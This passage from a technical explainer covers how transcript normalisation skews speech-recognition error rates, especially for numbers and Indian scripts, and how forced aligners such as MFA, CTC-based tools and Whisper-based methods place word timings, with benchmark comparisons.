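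Outside English, the Whisper normaliser doesn't convert numbers. If the reference spells out "1984" and the recogniser writes digits, every word of the spelled-out year counts as an error. By Kacprzak and Fraś's count, that is one error in German, four in Polish, five in Spanish and six in French. They wrote a number normaliser for Polish and tested it on 128 recordings from the Polish parliament, where it lowered Whisper's WER against spelled-out references from 15.34% to 13.32%.

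Whether numbers are normalised can also change which system looks better. On the Polish part of VoxPopuli, Kacprzak and Fraś tested Whisper with and without a prompt that encouraged it to spell out numbers. Without number normalisation, the prompted version had the lower WER against spelled-out references (7.52% versus 7.85%), but with normalisation the unprompted version had the lower WER (6.97% versus 7.23%).

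Rules that expand abbreviations apply regardless of context. Hugging Face's version turns every "st" into "saint", so "Main St." becomes "main saint" and doesn't match "Main Street". It also turns "rep" into "representative", even when "rep" means a repetition of an exercise. The two texts still match if both use the same abbreviation, because both then contain the same wrong word.

Some errors come from characters that look alike. A table in the code for Meta's MMS recognisers, which Hugging Face hosts, lists two curly quotation marks that people commonly type as apostrophes. None of the twelve steps in Whisper's normaliser converts them, so a "won't" with a curly apostrophe becomes "won t" instead of "will not". The same table lists invisible characters such as the zero-width space. The normaliser leaves these in place because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code and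 a category, doesn't class them as marks, symbols or punctuation. As a result, two words that look identical on screen count as different.

### Vowel signs in Indian scripts

For languages other than English, Radford and colleagues use a shorter procedure because, they write, they lacked the linguistic knowledge to build a normaliser for each one. The procedure deletes text in brackets, replaces every character that Unicode classes as a mark, symbol or punctuation with a space, converts the text to lower case and merges consecutive spaces. It keeps accents in French or Finnish because it first combines each letter and its accent into one character, which Unicode classes as a letter.

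Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam write most vowels as signs attached to a consonant, and Unicode classes those signs as marks. *What is lost in Normalization?* (Manohar, Pillai and Sherly, 2024) shows that normalization can remove them. For example, the Hindi sentence "yah ek udaharan hai" ("this is an example") becomes roughly "yah ek uda haran ha". It loses two vowel signs, and "udaharan" splits into two words.

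Both changes can lower the WER. Words that differ only in a vowel sign become identical, as with "ka", "ki" and "ke", three Hindi forms of "of". Long words break into short pieces, so a wrong vowel no longer makes the whole word count as an error, and the errors are divided by a larger number of reference words.

Manohar and colleagues measured the effect on FLEURS, a set of sentences that people read aloud in many languages. They scored Whisper's small model with and without the normaliser, and then did the same for versions with further training in each language:

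| Language | Fall in WER, original model (points) | Fall in WER, after further training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Finnish | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Hindi | 21.9 | 10.7 |
| Tamil | 41.5 | 21.3 |
| Malayalam | 152.2 | 34.1 |

Part of each fall is legitimate, because the normaliser also removes differences in punctuation. Judging by the English and Finnish rows, this probably accounts for three to five points. The original model's Malayalam figure means little because its WER was 287% before normalisation, but the right-hand column comes from usable models. Meta and AssemblyAI had adopted the same procedure for their own models, and it is part of Hugging Face's widely used software library, so the problem extended well beyond OpenAI's scores.

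PyPI's *whisper_normalizer*, a repackaged copy of Whisper's normaliser, now comes with a warning about Indian languages and a separate normaliser for them. *Script collapse in multilingual ASR* (2026), a benchmark that includes Pashto, Urdu and Tamil, uses different rules for each group of languages. In *SCRIBE* (2026), Manohar, Bhattacharya and colleagues present a scoring tool that keeps the vowel signs, accepts valid ways of joining words, and counts errors in words, numbers and punctuation separately. On legal dictation in Malayalam, their recogniser had an ordinary WER of 44.52%, but the tool's error rate for words alone was 15.96%.

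This issue has not affected the Open ASR Leaderboard so far, because its multilingual ranking covers only German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. However, the multilingual normaliser in Hugging Face's code removes accents by default, which turns the German word "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already).

Ordinary WER can also overstate errors in Indian languages, where a word often has several valid spellings. For *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (Bhogale, Javed and colleagues, 2026), experienced transcribers corrected a recogniser's output in 22 languages and kept any valid spelling. The corrected texts differed from the original human transcripts by 20.4% on average, partly because of spelling and partly because of human mistakes and unclear audio.

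They then had a language model list alternative spellings for every word, and 61 native speakers checked the lists. Accepting any listed spelling lowered their best recogniser's WER by 6.3 points on average and cut its lead over Google's Gemini from 18.1 to 11.5 points. *Vimarsha* (2026), another Indian benchmark, is similar but collects the alternatives from the output of several recognisers before people review them. These methods need native speakers for each language, but they don't delete anything that carries meaning.

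### Writing out text as people say it

Training a speech synthesiser requires the opposite conversion, from written to spoken form, because the text has to match the sounds in the recording. "1998" is "nineteen ninety-eight" as a year and "one thousand nine hundred and ninety-eight" as a quantity. "St." can be "Saint" or "Street". The recording would show which reading is correct, but most conversion programs use only the text.

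Coqui, an open-source speech synthesis toolkit, has a table of English abbreviations that always turns "St." into "saint". If a speaker says "Main Street" in a training recording transcribed as "Main St.", the voice learns to pair the sounds of "street" with the letters of "saint". A user who later types "Main St." will hear "Main saint".

Neural networks can use the surrounding words to choose the right reading, but their mistakes may be harder to notice. *Transformer-based Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications* (2022) gives the example of "50 ft" turning into "fifty inches". Kacprzak and Fraś cite earlier research that recommends combining these networks with hand-written rules to prevent such errors.

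Recognisers can also learn from text in spoken form. In *Typhoon ASR Real-time*, Sirichotedumrong, Na-Thalang and colleagues (2026) used spoken-form transcripts for 11,000 hours of Thai speech because some written forms are ambiguous. The digits "10150" could be a postal code, read one by one, or a quantity, and "6-7" could be a range or a subtraction. The team sent any transcript with digits or special punctuation to a person.

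They also trained Whisper Large-v3 on this data and compared it with a Thai recogniser of the same design trained on other data. On FLEURS, whose Thai references contain digits, their model had a higher character error rate (9.98% against 6.29%), but its rate was lower after they rewrote the references in spoken form (5.69% against 7.88%). It also had a lower rate on their own set of noisy video clips (6.32% against 10.36%). But much of their model's training text also came from a vote among three recognisers, so the gain can't be attributed to normalisation alone. Users who want digits such as "10150" also need another program to convert the words back.

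### Mixing corpora with different conventions

Large training sets combine corpora that follow different transcription rules. *Preference-ASR* (Koluguri, Meister and colleagues, 2026) compared seven common English corpora. LibriSpeech spells out numbers, SPGISpeech (financial meetings) uses digits, and Earnings-22 (company earnings calls) does both. AMI keeps "um" and "you know", while SPGISpeech removes them.

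Suppose that when someone says "twenty percent", 70% of the transcripts spell it out and 30% have "20%". If nothing else distinguishes the clips, the loss is lowest when the model gives the words a probability of 0.7 and the digits 0.3. The model will then mostly write the words, but a small change in the audio or the preceding text can make it write digits. It may also choose between the two based on some other feature that separates the corpora, as happens with models that write "Mr" or "Mister" depending on the source of the recording.

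Incomplete labels cause the same conflict. Wagner and colleagues note that some corpora mark laughter and coughs while others ignore them, so a model can be penalized for transcribing a laugh in one clip and for omitting one in the next. To avoid this, they extended their markers for verbatim and intended transcripts with separate markers for disfluencies and for sounds such as laughter. Each clip gets only the markers for what its transcribers labelled.

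Developers can convert the transcripts in every corpus to one form, which gives the model a consistent target but adds the conversion program's mistakes to the labels. Markers that identify the transcription convention avoid those mistakes, but they only work if developers know which convention each corpus follows, and a single corpus can follow two, as Earnings-22 does.

### How much to normalise before scoring

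Heavy normalisation is meant to make systems comparable. As of March 2026, the Open ASR Leaderboard compared 86 systems on 12 datasets (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Open ASR Leaderboard*). Some systems write punctuation and capitals and some don't, and the datasets differ just as much. Without normalisation, a system could rank higher because its formatting matched that of the datasets. In the hand-scored example above, nine of the ten apparent errors were formatting differences of this kind.

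*Preference-ASR*, by Koluguri (also an author of the leaderboard) and colleagues, argues that this removes distinctions users care about. They tested four models on clips chosen for their capitals and punctuation. With full normalisation, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal had the highest WER, 3.93%, compared with 3.32% to 3.75% for the others. When capitals and punctuation counted, it had the lowest, 5.88%, compared with 9.40% to 10.08%. The references keep each corpus's own formatting, so some of those errors reflect the corpora rather than the models. Still, someone choosing captioning software would want to see the second set of figures.

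There is a strong case for normalising transcripts when comparing how well English recognisers identify words, provided that everyone uses the same code. The top three systems in the leaderboard's English ranking had WERs of 5.42%, 5.47% and 5.52%, so a change to one number rule could reorder them. Users of the research toolkit Hyperion should record the normaliser's settings with every score, according to its documentation, *Text Normalization API*. Using the same code doesn't make scores for Indian languages comparable with English ones, because Whisper's basic procedure counts some wrong words as correct.

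## How forced alignment places words in time

Once the transcripts are in a standard form, an aligner finds when each word occurs in the recording. It takes the words and their order as given and searches for the times at which they best fit the sound. *Tradition or Innovation* (Rousso, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that this can be 200 to 400 times faster than marking the times by hand. But most aligners must assign a time to every word in the transcript, even if nobody said it.

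### Pronunciation dictionaries

The most widely used aligner is the Montreal Forced Aligner (MFA), which dates from 2016. It matches the recording against individual speech sounds (phones), so it needs a pronunciation dictionary that lists the phones in each word, such as "s" and "oh" for "so". *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues, 2026) reports that most pronunciations for version 3.0 came from Wiktionary, which is written by volunteers. If a word in the transcript isn't in the dictionary, another program can guess its phones from the spelling.

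When a word has more than one pronunciation, MFA chooses the one that best fits the audio, favoring those that were common in its training data. Users can also add rules that generate more variants, such as "water" with the quick "d"-like sound that Americans use. In one of McAuliffe and colleagues' tests, adding rules reduced the average error in phone boundaries from 13.8 to 12.9 milliseconds on Buckeye's conversations but raised it from 11.9 to 13.1 on TIMIT's read sentences.

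The dictionary also limits which languages the aligner can handle. Zolkepli needed an aligner for a Malaysian call centre and found that MFA had neither a dictionary nor an acoustic model for Malay or Indonesian (*Where Words Begin and End*, 2026).

### The Viterbi recursion

MFA represents a transcript as a hidden Markov model, a chain of states that the recording passes through in order. Each phone has three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. The states also depend on the neighbouring phones, because the "s" in "so" sounds slightly different from the "s" in "see". Each frame of the recording belongs to exactly one state, and the next frame belongs to either the same state or the following one.

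An acoustic model scores how well each frame fits each state. It learns this from transcribed speech that has no hand-marked times. The training software aligns the speech roughly, estimates from the result how each phone sounds, aligns again with the better estimates, and repeats.

A path is one way of assigning all the frames to states. Its score is the sum of its frames' scores, and the Viterbi algorithm finds the path with the highest score:

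V(t, j) = s(t, j) + max[ V(t − 1, j), V(t − 1, j − 1) ]

Here s(t, j) is the logarithm of the probability of frame t in state j, so scores closer to zero mean a better fit. V(t, j) is the best total of any path that reaches state j at frame t. That path was in state j or state j − 1 one frame earlier, so the program adds s(t, j) to the better of those two states' totals. A full model also adds a score for staying in a state or moving to the next one. If both are equally likely, this adds the same amount to every path, so the example below leaves it out.

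Suppose someone pauses and then says "so". To keep the table small, the recording has only six frames and each sound has one state. The scores are invented.

| Frame | Starts at | Score: silence | Score: "s" | Score: "oh" | Total: silence | Total: "s" | Total: "oh" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | −1 | −3 | −6 | **−1** | – | – |
| 2 | 10 ms | −1 | −3 | −5 | **−2** | −4 | – |
| 3 | 20 ms | −4 | −1 | −4 | −6 | **−3** | −8 |
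| 4 | 30 ms | −2 | −3 | −4 | −8 | **−6** | −7 |
| 5 | 40 ms | −6 | −5 | −1 | −14 | −11 | **−7** |
| 6 | 50 ms | −6 | −5 | −1 | −20 | −16 | **−8** |

The path has to start in silence, so the other two totals in frame 1 are empty. To fill in "oh" at frame 5, the program compares the totals for "oh" and "s" at frame 4, which are −7 and −6. It takes the higher total, −6, adds the score of −1 for "oh" at frame 5 and gets −7. It also records that this path came from "s". The path must end in the last sound, where the total at the last frame is −8. The program then follows its records backwards and finds silence in frames 1 and 2, "s" in frames 3 and 4, and "oh" in frames 5 and 6 (in bold). The word "so" therefore starts at 20 milliseconds.

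On its own, frame 4 fits silence best, perhaps because the "s" was faint. But the path can't return to silence once the "s" has begun, so the known order of the sounds prevents a mistake.

This example has only ten possible paths, so a person could check them all. A ten-second clip with 120 phones has far too many to check one by one, but the program can find the best path by filling in only about 360,000 table cells.

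Because frames start every 10 milliseconds, MFA can only place boundaries on a 10-millisecond grid. A phone must last at least 30 milliseconds, since each of its three states takes at least one frame. "Probably" has eight phones, so MFA gives it at least 240 milliseconds. If the speaker says "prolly" in 200 milliseconds and the dictionary lists only the full form, the aligner has to take the extra 40 milliseconds from a neighbouring word or pause.

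### Why CTC never learns the timing

CTC aligners work with characters, so they don't need a pronunciation dictionary. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) describes one that Meta built for its MMS project to split up recordings of the New Testament. The aligner converts every script to the letters a to z, so a single model can align 1,130 languages.

At each frame, a CTC model gives a probability to every character and to the blank. To turn a path into text, a program merges repeated characters and then removes the blanks. With an underscore for the blank, the five-frame paths "s_o__", "sssoo" and "___so" all become "so". In training, the probability of the transcript is the sum over all paths that produce it:

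loss = −log Σ P(path)

Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney point out in *Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?* (2021) that a model reaches the lowest possible loss, zero, if it gives probability 1 to any one of these paths. A path that puts "so" half a second late counts as much as one that puts it in the right place. The loss therefore never rewards correct timing. The model still has to detect the "s" in the audio to output it, which usually keeps the character somewhere near its sound.

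Zeyer and colleagues also explain why the blank takes over most frames. For a transcript of one character and a recording of five frames, there are 15 valid paths, which contain 75 frame labels. Of these, 40 are blanks and 35 are the character. With 100 frames, blanks make up 66% of the labels. An untrained model gives all paths the same probability, so its first updates push it towards the blank. Paths with many blanks then become more likely, which pushes the model further. The five-frame case was simulated with a model that ignored the audio. Blanks made up 53% of the labels in its paths at the start, and by the end the model gave the blank a probability of 72%. The proofs cover only very simple models, but researchers have often seen real models label nearly every frame as blank, with a thin spike for each character.

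To align a known transcript, a program runs the same kind of recursion, with optional blanks between the characters. It takes a word's start from the first frame assigned to one of its characters and its end from the last. The size of the table is a problem for long recordings. Some of Meta's recordings last 43 minutes, or 129,000 frames at one frame every 20 milliseconds. If the reader speaks 15 characters a second, the table has about five billion cells. Meta's program keeps only two rows of totals on the graphics processor and uses ordinary memory for the records needed to trace the path.

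Zolkepli compared the spikes from Meta's alignment model with the hand-marked edges of the 11,025 words in a clean TIMIT test set. For the median word, 67% of the frames between the marked start and end were blank. The first character frame came a median of 33 milliseconds after the marked start, and the last one ended a median of 26 milliseconds before the marked end. The aligned words are therefore too short, with gaps between them where the speech is continuous.

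Part of the delay could come from how people mark words. TIMIT counts the silence before the burst of a "t" or "k" as part of the sound, and the signal doesn't show where that silence begins. Forced alignment places words that start with such a silence a median of 54 milliseconds late. But it also places words that start with a vowel 33 milliseconds late, so the convention can explain only some of the delay. Telephone compression didn't change the delay.

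Developers use different rules to turn the spikes into word times. *CTC-TTS* (2026), a speech synthesis system, assigns each blank to the phone after it, and its developers say they don't intend its boundaries to be frame-accurate. *Earnings25* (2026), a corpus of company earnings calls, limits every word to 0.5 seconds so that words don't absorb the silence after them. This limit would also cut short a long word said slowly. *Improving Frame-level Classifier for Word Timings with Non-peaky CTC* (2023) uses the spikes only to find roughly where a word is and estimates its edges separately.

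Training can also include a label prior, which adjusts each label's probability for how common the label is overall, so that the blank loses its advantage. Zeyer and colleagues found that the spikes don't form when the loss includes this prior. *Less Peaky and More Accurate CTC Forced Alignment by Label Priors* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to alignment.

### Wildcards for speech that isn't in the text

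In many of Meta's recordings, the reader announces the chapter and the Bible version before the first verse, but the text starts with the verse. An ordinary aligner would try to match the opening words of the verse to the announcement. Meta's team therefore put a wildcard, written as a star, at the beginning of each chapter's text. The star has a probability of 1 at every frame, so it can match any audio without lowering the alignment's score. The team also replaced digits with stars, because the alignment model was trained on spelled-out numbers and they had no tools for spelling out numbers in over 1,000 languages. The function that came out of this work is now part of TorchAudio, a widely used software library. Zhang and Hira say in *CTC forced alignment API tutorial* that it can handle missing transcripts.

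A wildcard with no penalty can also absorb speech that belongs to a word. Suppose a star replaces the silence in the example above. The star has probability 1 in every frame, so its log score is always 0. The best path now assigns frames 1 to 3 to the star, frame 4 to the "s" and frames 5 and 6 to the "oh", for a total of −5. Assigning both frames 3 and 4 to the "s" would total −6. Frame 3 sounds most like an "s", but the path assigns it to the star, so the word starts 10 milliseconds late.

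One or two stars per recording do little harm of this kind. But ctc-forced-aligner, a popular package that uses Meta's model, inserts a star before every word by default. The package then assigns each word only the frames between its first and last spikes, plus half of the neighbouring blanks on each side. The last word gets all of the blanks after it. Zolkepli found that, with this setting, the last word of a TIMIT sentence ended a median of 135 milliseconds late. With stars only at the edges of the recording, the package was the most precise of four methods for reading word times from the same model.

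### Reading times from Whisper

Whisper's encoder turns the recording into a series of vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. Instead of assigning text to frames, its decoder gives every vector a weight for each piece of text, which determines how much that vector contributes. These cross-attention weights are often highest near the moment when the speaker says the word.

To get word times, a program arranges Whisper's attention weights in a grid, with the pieces of text on one side and time on the other. It then finds the best path that only moves forward in time, much as the Viterbi algorithm does. But Whisper was trained only to produce the right text, so nothing forces the weights to follow the speech closely. Of the 640 sets of weights in Whisper's large model, Zolkepli used the three that best matched boundaries marked by people, and the word times were still about twice as far off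 as MFA's. WhisperX, a popular add-on, instead uses a separate CTC model to align Whisper's transcript to the audio.

### Predicting word times directly

Newer aligners learn to predict word times directly. Zolkepli retrained Whisper to read a known transcript with two empty slots for each word, for its start and end. Whisper already has 1,501 special tokens for the times from 0.00 to 30.00 seconds, in steps of 20 milliseconds. At each slot, the model gives a probability to each of these tokens. A boundary at 1.234 seconds becomes a training target of 30% on 1.22 and 70% on 1.24. To produce a time, the program averages the times of the tokens around the most likely one, so the result can fall between steps.

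The position of the slots matters because Whisper's decoder has access only to the text before the current point. If the start slot comes before the word, the model has to place the start without access to the word itself. Putting both slots after the word cut the average error in word starts on Switchboard's telephone calls from 29.5 to 20.3 milliseconds. It made no difference on TIMIT's read sentences, where Zolkepli suggests that word starts are easy to find whatever the word is.

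These models need recordings with known word times, and few have been timed by hand. Zolkepli collected 47 hours in 87 languages. Most other developers take the times from an older aligner, and a model can learn that aligner's mistakes too. Vaidya, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *FuseAlign*, trained their aligner on about 78,000 hours timed by Gentle, an aligner similar to MFA. Their model learned the consistent patterns in Gentle's times first, then began to reproduce its errors. They reduced this by comparing Gentle's times with the predictions of several earlier copies of the model and dropping a time from training if the copies agreed with neither Gentle nor one another.

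### When the transcript is wrong

Suppose the speaker in the worked example still says "so", but the transcript has "slow". The path now has to pass through an "l" between the "s" and the "oh". If the "l" scores −7 in every frame, the best path puts it in frame 4, and the total falls from −8 to −12. The "s" keeps only frame 3, which is half its original length. With MFA's three states per phone, an extra word of four phones takes at least 120 milliseconds from the surrounding words or pauses.

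If the transcript omits a spoken word, the aligner must still assign that word's frames to something. MFA assigns them to a pause or stretches the neighbouring words to cover them. A CTC path can cover them with blanks, but it may also match characters from a neighbouring word to similar sounds in the missing one.

McAuliffe and colleagues write that small mismatches between transcript and audio often have only local effects but sometimes lead to catastrophic misalignment. Zolkepli tested this by changing about 10% of the words in TIMIT's transcripts and measuring the timing errors on the unchanged words. Inserting extra words raised MFA's average error from 19 to 35 milliseconds, and deleting words raised it to 65. With deletions, 3.4% of boundaries were more than half a second off. Zolkepli's released model, trained on transcripts with the same kinds of artificial errors, had an average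 error below 11 milliseconds with either insertions or deletions.

Real transcription errors are spread less evenly. When Vaidya and colleagues used Whisper's own transcripts of 73 varied clips, which omitted 8.8% of the words, the share of words that MFA placed more than 300 milliseconds off rose from 4.2% to 10.8%. The share more than 25 milliseconds off rose only from 64.9% to 67.2%, so most of the increase was in large errors.

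A few aligners can leave out a transcript word that doesn't seem to be in the audio. Gentle searches again wherever the text and audio don't match and rejects words it can't find. FuseAlign places each word independently, so one wrong word needn't shift the others. It also estimates the probability that each word occurs in the audio and marks the word as absent if the probability is below 10%. Vaidya and colleagues trained this estimate by inserting random words into transcripts. Both aligners check only the words in the transcript, so they don't detect speech that the transcript leaves out.

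### What the confidence score reveals

An aligner returns times even for the wrong text, so Meta's team calculated a score to find bad matches:

score = (1/T) × [log P(forced path) − log P(free path)]

T is the length of the audio. The forced path has to produce the transcript, while the free path takes the most likely label at each frame. The score is near zero if the transcript is close to the model's most likely output, and it falls as the two diverge. In the worked example, the free path totals −7. The transcript "so" scores (−8 + 7)/6, or about −0.17, and "slow" scores (−12 + 7)/6, or about −0.83. After listening to samples in several languages, the team kept clips with a score above −0.2 to train a better alignment model.

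Because the score is an average, a single wrong word has little effect on it in a long clip. Meta's clips average about 12 seconds, or 600 frames, so a typical clip's total can drop by 120 points before its score falls below −0.2. If a wrong word lowers the total by 30 points and everything else matches, the clip scores −0.05 and passes. A low score can also mean that the alignment model is poor at the language, although the team did find many incorrect alignments using the score.

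After realigning everything with the better model, the team still found bad clips, because some readers had paraphrased the text or added their own interpretation. They trained a recogniser for each language on half of the clips from each recording and ran it on the other half. They then discarded clips with a character error rate above 10%, about 1.7% of the total.

MFA also reports measures for each utterance, and McAuliffe and colleagues used them to find wrong transcripts and dictionary entries in their training data. Widespread alignment failure can reveal a problem with a whole recording. *The Multilingual TEDx Corpus for Speech Recognition and Translation* (2021) describes two talks in which most segments failed to align. Their transcripts turned out to be translations into a dialect, and both talks were left out of the corpus.

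## How accurate aligners are and what their errors do

Developers test an aligner by comparing its word times with times that people marked by hand, but people disagree about these times too. Four transcribers of the Buckeye conversations agreed exactly on 43% of word boundaries and were 26 milliseconds apart on average, according to a study that Zolkepli cites. Three people labelling spontaneous German agreed more closely, placing 93% of phone boundaries within 20 milliseconds of each other. Recordings from outside the laboratory are harder to label. On AlignBench, a set of varied real-world clips that Vaidya and colleagues collected to test FuseAlign, pairs of annotators placed only 64% of word boundaries within 25 milliseconds of each other.

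Word boundaries are hard to place partly because sounds run together, so there may be no single moment when one word stops and the next starts. Most speakers say one long "s" in "gas station", for example. Zolkepli estimates that an aligner has reached the level of human agreement on clean speech when it places 80 to 90% of boundaries within 20 to 25 milliseconds of the reference. Higher scores mostly reflect how well the aligner matches the habits of the people who labelled the reference corpus.

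### Nine set-ups on the same recordings

Zolkepli, who works for the Malaysian company Scicom, compared nine set-ups, each with its default settings because most people never change them. Two use the Montreal Forced Aligner (MFA) with different English models. Four use Meta's CTC alignment model with different decoders, the programs that turn its output into word times. The others are WhisperX, Qwen3-ForcedAligner from Alibaba's Qwen team, and stable-ts, which reads word times from Whisper's cross-attention. Scicom built only one of these tools, a decoder that is part of its transcription service.

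The test recordings were 1,344 read sentences from TIMIT, 1,000 stretches of conversation from Buckeye and 932 utterances from Switchboard's landline calls, about 29,000 words in all. Every aligner received the correct transcript. The error is the average distance between the word starts and ends marked by the aligner and those marked by humans. In the bias column, a positive number means the aligner marked them late.

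| Aligner | TIMIT, error (ms) | TIMIT, within 20 ms | TIMIT, median bias of starts / ends (ms) | Buckeye, error (ms) | Switchboard, error (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA, ARPAbet model | 19.1 | 68.2% | −3 / +2 | 21.0 | 36.5 |
| MFA, international phone set | 21.3 | 64.5% | −3 / +2 | 24.4 | 40.5 |
| Meta's CTC model, stars only at the edges | 29.2 | 45.5% | +10 / +10 | 37.0 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-ForcedAligner | 30.1 | 41.0% | −4 / −2 | 30.9 | 42.3 |
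| Meta's CTC model, Scicom's decoder | 35.6 | 35.4% | +30 / −18 | 40.3 | 46.9 |
| Meta's CTC model, TorchAudio's decoder | 37.5 | 35.0% | +40 / −18 | 41.4 | 47.8 |
| Meta's CTC model, star before every word | 46.8 | 31.0% | +34 / −22 | 43.3 | 71.6 |
| WhisperX | 46.9 | 29.5% | +60 / +1 | 50.2 | 53.7 |
| stable-ts | 77.5 | 20.6% | −22 / −51 | 61.3 | 67.2 |

MFA has the lowest error on all three corpora. On Buckeye, its average error is 21 milliseconds, less than the 26-millisecond difference between the corpus's own transcribers. On TIMIT, however, only 68% of its boundaries fall within 20 milliseconds.

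The four rows for Meta's model use the same outputs with different decoders, yet the error on TIMIT ranges from 29.2 to 46.8 milliseconds. An accuracy figure for such a model means little unless the decoder is named. Some of the error is consistent. WhisperX marks word starts a median of 60 milliseconds late but word ends almost exactly on time, so a developer could shift the starts earlier.

MFA placed 64.2% of boundaries within 20 milliseconds on Switchboard, nearly the same share as on TIMIT, but its average error was almost twice as large because some boundaries were far off. Vaidya and colleagues point out that when software cuts audio at a misplaced boundary, an error of tens of milliseconds can clip a consonant, and an error of a few hundred can put the cut inside the neighbouring word.

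### Telephone audio

Zolkepli found almost no earlier tests of aligners on telephone audio, so he simulated it by limiting the TIMIT recordings to the telephone band, reducing them to 8 kHz and passing them through five compression formats, correcting for the delay that some formats add. The narrower band alone raised MFA's error from 19.1 to 25.3 milliseconds and Qwen3-ForcedAligner's from 30.1 to 52.7. The error of Meta's CTC model with TorchAudio's decoder barely changed, from 37.5 to 37.9. Most of the compression formats added little further error, though MP3 raised Qwen3-ForcedAligner's to 64.8. MFA was still the most precise, but its lead over the best CTC set-up, which had an error of 29.8 milliseconds at 8 kHz, was much smaller.

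Zolkepli then trained his own aligner, the version of Whisper with time slots, on boundaries that people had placed or corrected. The released model has an error of 10.6 milliseconds on TIMIT and 16.0 on Switchboard, less than half of MFA's 36.5. Much of its accuracy on telephone speech comes from training on degraded audio. An earlier version trained only on clean recordings had an error of 10.4 milliseconds on clean TIMIT and 17.1 on TIMIT converted to simulated telephone formats. When half of the training clips were degraded in the same way, the error rose only from 10.5 to 11.2.

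These scores overstate the model's accuracy, as Zolkepli acknowledges, because it trained on other speakers from the same corpora and so learned their labelling conventions. A fairer comparison is his test on Korean speech, which compared a version trained only on English with MFA's own Korean model. The English-trained version placed 79.1% of boundaries within 20 milliseconds, against 70.2% for MFA, but its average error was higher (24.2 against 21.3 milliseconds) because more of its boundaries were over half a second off. The test had only four speakers, but it suggests that part of the model's advantage is real and part comes from having trained on the same corpora.

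### How MFA's developers improved and tested it

McAuliffe and colleagues, who develop MFA, ran their own comparison for version 3.0. They measured an average word-boundary error of 19.9 milliseconds on TIMIT and 21.8 on Buckeye, close to Zolkepli's figures. Their headline figure of less than 15 milliseconds is for boundaries between phones.

Two aligners had smaller errors than MFA on TIMIT. MAUS, from Munich, had an error of 17.9 milliseconds, and MAPS, a neural network, had 18.9. On Buckeye their errors rose to 32.8 and 54.4 milliseconds, and MFA had the smallest error of all the aligners. McAuliffe and colleagues think MAPS's TIMIT result probably looks better than it should because MAPS was trained on TIMIT.

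The MFA team attributes much of the aligner's quality to cleaning its training data by hand. They looked at poor alignments, found the cause, corrected the same problem across the whole corpus and repeated the process. The problems included wrong transcripts, missing or incorrect speaker labels, heavy background noise and text normalisation errors. Some errors remain because there is so much data. The English model with the international phone set alone uses about 3,500 hours of speech.

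To limit the effect of the remaining errors, they train in stages. The first rounds use 10,000 to 20,000 read utterances from clean corpora. They add conversational speech once the model can align reasonably well, and noisy collections such as Common Voice only in the last round. They use this order because each round learns from the previous round's alignments, so an early mistake can spread. For languages such as Russian and Czech, where Common Voice supplies most of the data, they also corrected some alignments by hand and had the training software follow the corrections.

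The evaluation doesn't show how much the cleaning or the staging helped. The ARPAbet model improved most clearly, with its word boundary error on TIMIT falling from 28.2 to 19.9 milliseconds between versions 1.0 and 3.0. Both versions were trained on the same 982 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks, which contain only read speech, so moving from clean to noisy corpora can't explain the gain. The larger model, which was trained on the noisier data, was slightly worse on TIMIT and Buckeye, at 22.3 and 25.4 milliseconds. Its broader training may help with accents and recording conditions that these corpora lack.

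### Why benchmarks give different figures

*FA-Bench* (Chu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open models and 9 commercial services. Neither MFA's developers nor Zolkepli took part, but the benchmark isn't fully independent, because its lead authors work for Olewave, which sells Olign, one of the top-scoring aligners.

Here are the average word-boundary errors on clean TIMIT in the three comparisons, in milliseconds:

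| Aligner | Zolkepli | McAuliffe and colleagues | Chu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | 19.1 | 19.9 | 21.8 |
| MAPS | – | 18.9 | 25.5 |
| Charsiu | – | 27.2 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-ForcedAligner | 30.1 | – | 32.2 |
| NeMo | – | 78.2 | 47.4 |
| WhisperX | 46.9 | 110.0 | 37.2 |
| stable-ts | 77.5 | – | 96.8 |

Different teams measured nearly the same error for MFA, but their figures for WhisperX differ threefold. One reason is that McAuliffe and colleagues scored only the starts of words, which WhisperX marks late. Scoring only the starts matters less for MFA because MFA rarely leaves a gap between words, so the end of one word is usually the start of the next. The teams also used different parts of TIMIT and may have used different versions of the software.

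Chu and colleagues prefer an F1 score to the average error. It counts a boundary as correct if it falls within 20 milliseconds of the human one and the words on both sides are right. On clean TIMIT, Olign scored 0.78 and MFA 0.64. Olign also had the higher F1 on Buckeye, although MFA's average error there was slightly lower (21.3 against 22.5 milliseconds). Chu and colleagues state that Olign did not train on the test speakers. It may still have trained on other speakers from the same corpora, which would give it the advantage that Zolkepli's model had.

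They also added noise, music, background voices and echo to the recordings. The average error on TIMIT rose from 25.5 to 110.0 milliseconds for MAPS and from 21.8 to 30.2 for MFA. As with telephone audio, Meta's CTC aligner was less precise to begin with, but its error barely changed, staying at about 31 milliseconds.

Many developers skip the aligner and use the recogniser's own word times. Chu and colleagues found that Whisper placed both the start and the end of a word about 150 milliseconds early. Its word lengths were right to within 16 milliseconds, so checking only the lengths would miss the error. Seven of the eight commercial recognisers started words late, three of them by more than 50 milliseconds. Passing the recogniser's transcript to a separate aligner helped, and Google's recogniser followed by Olign had an F1 about 40% higher on average than Google's own times.

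AlignBench comes closest to everyday recordings. It has 50 minutes of audio from The People's Speech, VoxPopuli and AMI, chosen to resemble what people edit with text-based audio software. Vaidya and colleagues, who built both the benchmark and FuseAlign, work for Descript, which makes such software. They ignore errors that only move a boundary within a pause, since a cut there is inaudible. Even with correct transcripts, MFA placed 4.2% of words more than 300 milliseconds off on AlignBench, compared with 0.16% on TIMIT. Of the six aligners they tested on AlignBench, MFA had the highest rate of these errors and FuseAlign the lowest, at 0.38%. A developer who chose MFA for its TIMIT score could get many more large errors than expected on meetings and web audio.

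### Pauses that nobody made

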